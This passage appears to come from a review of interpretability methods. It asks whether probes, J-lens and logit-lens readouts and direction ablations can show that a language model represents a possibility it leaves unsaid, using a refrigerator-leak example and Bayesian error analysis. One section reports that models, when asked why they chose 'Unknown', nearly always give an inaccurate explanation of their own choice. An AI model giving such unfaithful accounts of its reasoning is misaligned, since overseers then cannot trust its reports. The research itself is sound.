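
The model must represent in some form that the text is Spanish, or it could not continue it. The swap changed only the question tokens, so the model could still copy the language from the passage's activations. The result for the inserted sentence is harder to interpret because a swap only exchanges the amounts of two vectors. Question tokens that carried both "Spanish" and "French" still carried two languages afterwards, so "yes, the passage switches" would remain the right answer even for a model that relied on these vectors.

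A broader test by Gurnee and colleagues supports the distinction between the tasks. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on trivia questions, analogies and translation fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On two-hop questions, the strongest version of the removal reduced the model's accuracy to near zero.

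This might carry over to the refrigerator example. Picking a leak from a list of causes resembles answering a multiple-choice question, while suggesting a leak unprompted is closer to the tasks on which performance fell. If the result does carry over, a model could recognise a leak on a checklist without the representation it would need to suggest one.

### Removing a falsehood from Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a probe with a word direction in Minerva-7B, a small open model trained mainly on Italian and English. They wrote prompts containing falsehoods, such as "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, Minerva answered as if it were true for 18 of 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, it did so for only one to four facts,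 depending on the wording.

In 25 of the wrong answers, the J-lens still ranked the true word (here "Paris") in its top ten somewhere in layers 19 to 29. Davide and Collovà removed various directions from these layers at every position and reran the model to get a new answer.

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False word ("London") | 11 of 25 | 22 |
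| True word ("Paris") | 0 | 12 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

The truth probe, a linear probe, was trained on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones. It was right 77% of the time at its best layer, yet removing its direction restored no correct answers. The paper concludes that information that can be decoded from a model does not necessarily control what the model says.

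That may well be true in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the two removals should have different effects even if the model uses both directions. The prompt contains the word "London", and removing its direction at every position weakens both the model's reading of that word and its tendency to write it, so the next candidate can become the answer. In the 25 prompts, the true word already ranked highly, so the next candidate was often the right one. The prompt also still contains "capital of France", so the model could have retrieved "Paris" afresh once the "London" direction was removed.

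We would expect removing the probe's direction to restore no answers in these 25 cases, whether or not Minerva uses that direction. If Minerva uses a signal for "this premise is false" when it corrects users, removing the signal should make it correct them less often, and in these cases it had already failed to correct them. A more informative test would remove the direction on prompts where Minerva rejects the falsehood, and check whether it then accepts it.

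The removal also took place in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%, rather than at layer 10, where it reached 77%. If the model had already used the signal before layer 19, the removal came too late. Because only the probe's direction was removed, other directions may have carried the same information, as in Jiang's example.

The successful removal is more convincing as evidence that the false word's direction matters. Two human annotators judged the answers without knowing which direction had been removed, and removing the true word's direction changed many answers without correcting any. But removing the false word's direction also made three answers worse, and 18 of the 25 prompts used the same kind of falsehood. These results all come from one small model. They are equally consistent with a model that knew the truth and suppressed it and with one that simply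 ranked "Paris" second.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows why researchers need to predict the sign of an effect before testing for it. At one stage of training, a small model did worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. A linear direction encoded whether a name had appeared before, which might have caused the errors. The direction did affect the answers, but it did not cause the errors, because removing it lowered accuracy further, from 31.7% to 29.0%, and removing four times as much lowered it to 23.0%.

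In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a slightly larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. The two rankings had little in common. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

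Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the first group of features for their effect on the answer. When they selected features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Even the features that only the probe relied on had far more effect than random ones.

The answers did not become more accurate either. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features counted as evidence for "True", so removing them favoured "False" whether or not the statement was true.

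### Readable long before it matters

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when during training a readable direction begins to influence a model's answers. The study uses six models of up to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family whose developers released copies from many stages of training. At eight of these stages, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, Xun trained linear probes to read a target variable in four kinds of task, then added each probe's direction to the activations to see whether the model's answers moved towards the right one.

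From step 1,000 onwards, the probes for every model could rank a pair of examples, one from each class, correctly at least 99% of the time. The models' own answers distinguished the classes much later. The share of pairs ranked correctly by the largest model's answers rose from 52%, barely better than chance, to 91% at the end of training.

Adding the probe's direction hardly ever helped. Xun compared its effect with that of equally large random changes across 48 combinations of model and training stage. In 43, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random changes' effects. In four others, all in the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It clearly helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that improvement was gone by step 16,000.

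By the end of training, no model's representations had become causal on this measure, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable first and causal later. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the range by chance, so the single improvement could easily be one of them. The results show that a variable can stay readable for a whole training run while the probe's direction has almost no effect on the answer.

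One likely reason is that the probes detected something simple in the prompt. After 1,000 training steps, the models had learned very little, and their answers were close to guesses. A variable that a probe can read almost perfectly at that stage may depend mostly on which words the prompt contains. Xun also kept the intervention deliberately simple, adding one direction at a single layer. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect anywhere in the study, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

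Xun had set two hypotheses in advance about when models become controllable, and the results settled neither. Repeating the experiment on two sizes of another open model, OLMo 2, gave similar results, but they counted as weak under the study's own rules. The study is a single-author preprint. Its tasks are short questions with fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about how a model uses a suspicion in a longer conversation.

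### How interventions mislead

A successful intervention may put the model into a state it would never enter by itself. This is why inserting a new sport in the experiment above could not show that the model had been considering that sport. Makelov and colleagues, as summarised by Jiang, found a subtler version of this problem. An intervention can change the output as if the model used a feature, when the intervention actually works through a pathway that is normally dormant.

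Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the description suggests a leak and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would make the model write "leak" if it rose. A researcher has found the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which separates leaks from other faults perfectly. She takes the activation (0, 0) from a description without a leak and adds v/√2, the component of (1, 0) along v. The result is (½, ½), and the model writes "leak" because the second coordinate has risen. She may conclude that the model uses v to diagnose leaks, but in ordinary use it doesn't, because later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second stays at 0.

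Interventions can also act through correlated directions. Removing "leak" might change the answer only because it also weakens overlapping directions such as "drip". Removing a related concept, such as a worn door seal, is a better control than removing a random direction, which in a space with thousands of dimensions overlaps with hardly anything meaningful. As another check, Elazar and colleagues removed a property, then gave the model the correct labels for it and retrained the output layer. This restored BERT's accuracy completely for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also taken out other information.

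Finally, backup pathways can hide the effect of a removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, because those layers had recovered most of the information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model. This reduced a behaviour it calls derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one experiment, and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. The paper concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

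### Testing a possibility that the answer omits

In the successful experiments in this section, such as the two-hop swaps, researchers could check an answer that depended on the concept. When the model omits a possibility, there may be no such answer. If the model blames dusty coils and does not mention a leak, removing its representation of a leak might leave the reply unchanged, even if the model had considered one.

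A researcher therefore has to look for effects elsewhere. If the model represents a leak as a possible cause, this might affect which question it asks next, how firmly it blames the dust, or whether it advises calling a technician. She could replace "leak" with "fan" in the model's activations on a description that includes low pressure, and predict that the model will ask whether the fan is turning instead of whether there is oil near the pipes. The same swap should do little when the description says someone has unplugged the refrigerator. Replacing "leak" with "drip" would help check that the model isn't just responding to a change in vocabulary.

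If these predictions held, we would know that the representation affects how the model handles this particular fault, which a readout alone cannot show. We still would not know how much probability the model assigned to a leak, or why its reply did not mention one. The model might produce a question about oil either to confirm a leak it rates as likely or to rule out one it rates as unlikely.

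## Can the absence of a signal show that a model is unaware?

Suppose that no readout shows a leak while the model processes the description of the refrigerator, and that the model neither mentions a leak nor asks about oil near the pipes. The model may have been unaware of the possibility, but a blank readout has several possible explanations:

1. The model has no active representation of a leak and could not have formed one, because it never learned that refrigerators can lose refrigerant.
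2. The model has learned this, but the description did not trigger the knowledge.
3. The model represents a leak at a layer or position that the readout did not cover. When Davide and Collovà looked for the true answer behind 29 of Minerva's errors, the J-lens found it in 25 cases between 61% and 94% of the way through the layers, but in only 17 cases in the last 6%.
4. The possibility has no single-token name. Davide and Collovà had to set aside 15 test items for this reason.
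5. The information lies outside the part of the activation that the readout can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues took vectors for concepts they could name openly and found that the J-space typically contained only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance.
6. The readout is too weak. The success rate of one of Sion's probes on a simple test rose from 39% to 62% to 75% as the number of training graphs grew from about 218 to 421 to 852, although the model stayed the same.

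Only the first two are cases of unawareness. The other four are failures of measurement.

A blank J-lens may be better evidence of what the model is ready to report than of what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their experiment in which Claude thinks of a sport and then names it, but this time swapped either the J-space part of each concept's vector or the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. When they also held the J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the remainders had no effect. So if a leak is missing from the J-space, the model is probably not about to name it. The model may still use the information, as it does when it continues a story in the past tense while "past" is far down the J-lens ranking.

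### How much a blank readout tells us

The strength of the evidence depends on two error rates. The sensitivity s is the probability that the readout detects a leak when the model represents one. The false-positive rate f is the probability that it reports a leak when the model does not. If π is the probability of a representation before the measurement, Bayes' rule gives

P(represented | blank) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

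If π = 0.3 and f = 0.05, a sensitivity of 0.8 gives a numerator of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and a denominator of 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.725, so a blank readout lowers the probability from 0.3 to about 0.08. A sensitivity of 0.3 gives 0.21 / 0.875 = 0.24, which is only slightly below 0.3.

A positive result from the weaker probe would still raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the stronger one. A weak probe with few false alarms can therefore provide evidence that a model represents something, but little evidence that it does not.

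Whenever a probe's sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate, a blank readout makes it less probable that the model represents the concept. Davide and Collovà therefore go too far when they write that the absence of a signal is never evidence that a concept is absent, though their claim is close to the truth for a probe with a sensitivity of 0.3.

The starting probability, π, matters too. If the description includes low pressure and an oily residue, a researcher might set π at 0.7. A blank readout from the stronger probe then lowers the probability only to 0.33.

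Repeating the measurement helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. Ten independent blank readouts, each with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, would reduce the probability that the model is aware of the leak from 0.3 to 0.02. If all ten miss the leak because no single token names it, they count as only one measurement, and the probability stays at 0.24. Readouts from neighbouring layers using the same lens are much closer to the second case.

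### Estimating sensitivity with positive controls

A positive control is an input for which researchers have independent reason to believe that the model represents the possibility. If the probe detects a leak in 32 of 40 such inputs, its estimated sensitivity is 0.8. With so few inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the probability that the model represents a leak despite a blank readout could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.05. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate in the same way from negative controls, such as descriptions of unplugged refrigerators.

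Controls that name the leak are the easiest to write, but they can be badly misleading. Suppose the probe succeeds on 38 of 40 descriptions that say "the refrigerant has leaked", but on only 12 of 40 that imply a leak through other details. A researcher who uses the first success rate will conclude that, when the probe detects nothing, the probability that the model represents a leak is 0.02. If the description doesn't name the leak, the correct probability is 0.24.

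Controls that don't name the concept are harder to find, because the researcher needs some other evidence that the model represents it. One option is a two-hop question. A model that correctly counts the legs of "the animal that spins webs" has probably represented a spider, and a successful swap can confirm this. However, the model needs the spider to answer the question, and a leak it doesn't need for its answer may leave a weaker signal. Models trained to keep a secret have a similar drawback. Researchers can also choose descriptions after which the model goes on to mention a leak, but this favours strong signals too. Sensitivity measured on controls will therefore often be higher than sensitivity to a passing, unspoken possibility.

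Researchers could also add a direction for "leak" to the activations, reduce its strength step by step, and record when the readout stops detecting it. The direction should come from a method other than the J-lens, because a J-lens will detect its own vector. This would give a detection limit, though nobody knows how strong a naturally occurring suspicion is.

Sion interpreted the null result on unchosen paths only after the probe had passed a positive control on the chosen branch. Sion cautions that a probe that passes this control may still not detect every form in which the model might encode the unchosen branch. The model may represent the chosen branch more explicitly because it chose it.

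### Suppressed or not represented?

Davide and Collovà sort Minerva's responses to false premises into three groups. A truth is "verbalized" if the model states it. If the model repeats the falsehood instead, the truth is "suppressed" if the J-lens ranks the true word among its top k words somewhere in layers 19 to 29, and "not represented" if it does not. They use k = 10. Of the 29 errors that this method can classify, the split depends on k as follows:

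| Cut-off k | Suppressed | Not represented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 4 |

Five errors move from "not represented" to "suppressed" between ranks 5 and 10, although Davide and Collovà describe the count as stable from rank 5 onwards. This more than halves the group in which the model supposedly lacks the truth. When a word moves from rank 11 to rank 10, its label changes, but the change may not reflect any important difference in the model.

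The choice of lens has a similar effect. With the logit lens and the same cut-off, only 21 errors count as suppressed. In the four cases where the lenses disagree, the true word ranks 8th or 9th in the J-lens and between 17th and 21st in the logit lens. A cut-off of 25 would have given these cases the same label under both lenses.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many truths the model fails to represent. Its main results leave four errors in the "not represented" group, but its discussion of limitations counts six. It attributes five of those to words that take several tokens and describes the sixth as a possible genuine gap. Either way, there are too few cases to show what results to expect when a model does not represent the truth.

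A higher k finds more weak signals, but also more words that the model merely associates with the prompt. The cut-off turns a lens's rank into a decision, so it has a false-positive rate. Davide and Collovà don't report one because they consider a lens's output a rank instead of a decision. They could estimate it by checking how often a related but incorrect word, such as "Lyon" in the question about the capital of France, reaches the top ten.

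They do report false alarms for their truth probe. In the same layers, it indicated a truth in 14 of the 29 errors and raised a false alarm on 5 of 20 prompts with true premises. Even if Minerva represented the truth in all 29 cases, the probe's sensitivity would be only 48%, with a false-positive rate of 25%. A positive result would then raise a starting probability of 0.3 to 0.45, and a negative result would lower it to 0.23, so neither is strong evidence about an individual prompt.

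The word "suppressed" is also too strong for what the ranks show, since a true word at rank 9 might just be the ninth most prominent association. The label "not represented" is too strong for a negative result, because the J-lens could miss a word that the model does represent. "Found by the J-lens" and "not found" would describe the measurements more accurately.

### Answers that models recognise but do not give

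Models can recognise correct answers that they almost never produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to every question from each model and had another language model mark them correct or incorrect. If the correct answer from their dataset had not come up, they added it.

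They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. For a given score, the model's knowledge of a fact is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

Some scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The other score comes from a linear probe on the activations after the model has processed the question together with a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for the probe than for every output-based score.

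One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores to four of the six candidate answers:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

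Two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of producing the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

On average across all models and question types, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had come up and that the correct answer's output probability was below 1%.

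The answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. If it had a 0.3% chance of appearing in each sample, it would have appeared at least once with 95% probability, so its true chance was very likely lower. This limits how often the model says the answer, but does not show whether the model's activations represented it.

The probe does not show this either, because it reads the activations only after someone has named the answer. The results show that the model can recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct, but not that it represented this answer before it wrote "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a model may not even consider an answer it knows. Similarly, a model could recognise a leak as a plausible fault when someone suggests it, even if it was unaware of that possibility before.

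Some of the hidden knowledge may also come from the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, so it could have learned what a plausible spouse or record label looks like. A classifier trained on the text of the same answers would show how much this learning contributes. The 9% is also less surprising if there were few incorrect candidates. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about 2% of the time with 50 incorrect candidates, but 20% of the time with four.

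In practice, however, naming the right answer can help a great deal. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, it was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. A checklist of faults could provide the same kind of improvement.

### Unaware, doubtful or silent

The three explanations for an omission correspond to an unaware model, a doubtful model, which considers a leak unlikely, and a silent model, which considers it fairly likely but does not mention it. If the readouts worked well, and the mention really carried no evidence, we would expect the following:

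| Model | Readout before the mention | Readout after the mention | Answer after an uninformative mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No more signal than for an unplugged refrigerator | Rises by more than the words alone explain | May add a leak and reassess the other causes |
| Doubtful | Signal present | Rises mainly because of the words | May mention a leak, but still as unlikely |
| Silent | Signal present | Rises mainly because of the words | May now mention a leak, without reassessing its probability |

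A readout taken before the name is mentioned distinguishes the unaware model from the other two, provided the readout is sensitive enough. A readout taken afterward is less useful, because the name leaves a trace in every model.

The answers alone are ambiguous. Both the unaware and the silent model may add a leak to their list once someone mentions it. If the unaware model then assigns the leak a low probability, it will answer much like the doubtful one. To tell a doubtful model from a silent one, the researcher needs to measure the probability the model assigns to a leak.

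The strength of the readout does not measure how probable the model thinks a leak is. A faint signal for "leak" might mean that the model considers a leak unlikely, or that it represents a leak along a direction the readout mostly misses, as in the past-tense example. The words "there is certainly no leak" could also produce a strong signal in a model that gives a leak almost no chance.

Competition between words can also make a signal look faint. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, and the J-lens gives "dust" a score of 3 and "leak", "leaks" and "leakage" a score of 2 each. The softmax then gives "dust" 48% and each of the other words 17%. "Dust" comes first, although the three words for a leak add up to 52%. Neither the 17% nor the 52% is the model's estimate of how likely a leak is.

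The Volvo example has the same problem. "Volvo Buses" received by far the highest probe score of any candidate, but that score was only 0.465, which would be slightly less than even odds if read as a probability. Before treating a readout as a probability, researchers would have to show that it changes appropriately with the evidence for and against a leak.

### When offering an option changes the answer

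A model's answer may also change after a possibility is mentioned because models respond to being offered an option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic questions whose correct answer was always "True" or "False", then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The current version of the paper tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On average, the three models' accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and they chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions.

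The word used for the extra option hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the share of questions for which the models chose that option changed by at most 6.2 points. One response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". But adding "Unknown" to questions that already had four options had little effect.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option, "Unknown", and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models now got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the models could answer the questions but had declined to, which is true of only some of the questions. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% corresponds to k = 0.32. On this simple assumption, the models could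 answer about a third of the questions and were rightly uncertain about the others. They also chose "Unknown" more often on questions that needed more steps, and far more often on questions for which it was the correct answer. Both the availability of the option and real uncertainty therefore contributed to the models' choosing "Unknown".

The models' explanations of their own choices are little help. When Ling and colleagues asked whether a model had chosen "Unknown" because it was unable to answer or because nobody could, it gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases, even though every question had a definite answer. The follow-up question also offered only two options, so it may have influenced the replies in the same way.

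The researchers also applied the logit lens to versions of Olmo 3 7B and found that the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in later layers. They conclude that a late step overrides an answer the model has already worked out. But the logit lens often misses concepts in earlier layers, so the weak signal there may be a measurement failure. The model's written reasoning is better evidence. A separate classifier judged that the reasoning had reached the correct answer in 40.6% of the cases where the model then chose "Unknown".

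In the refrigerator example, a model might therefore add a leak to its list because the user suggested one, whether or not it had already represented a leak. The Volvo table includes a case of this tendency to agree with suggestions. When asked whether a proposed answer was correct, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". But "leak" is a specific claim and cannot stand in for general uncertainty as "Cerulean" can, so the effect may differ in size from the one in Ling and colleagues' study.

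A researcher can estimate the effect by also offering an option that should not matter. In one conversation she asks, "Could the refrigerant have leaked?", and in another, "Could the shelf brackets have come loose?" If the model adds the brackets to its list of causes as readily as the leak, its answers mostly reflect what the question offered. She could also tell the model that a computer picked the suggestion at random from a long list, so that the question reveals less about what the user suspects. The model might not treat this statement as true, though, so she would need to test whether it changes the answers.
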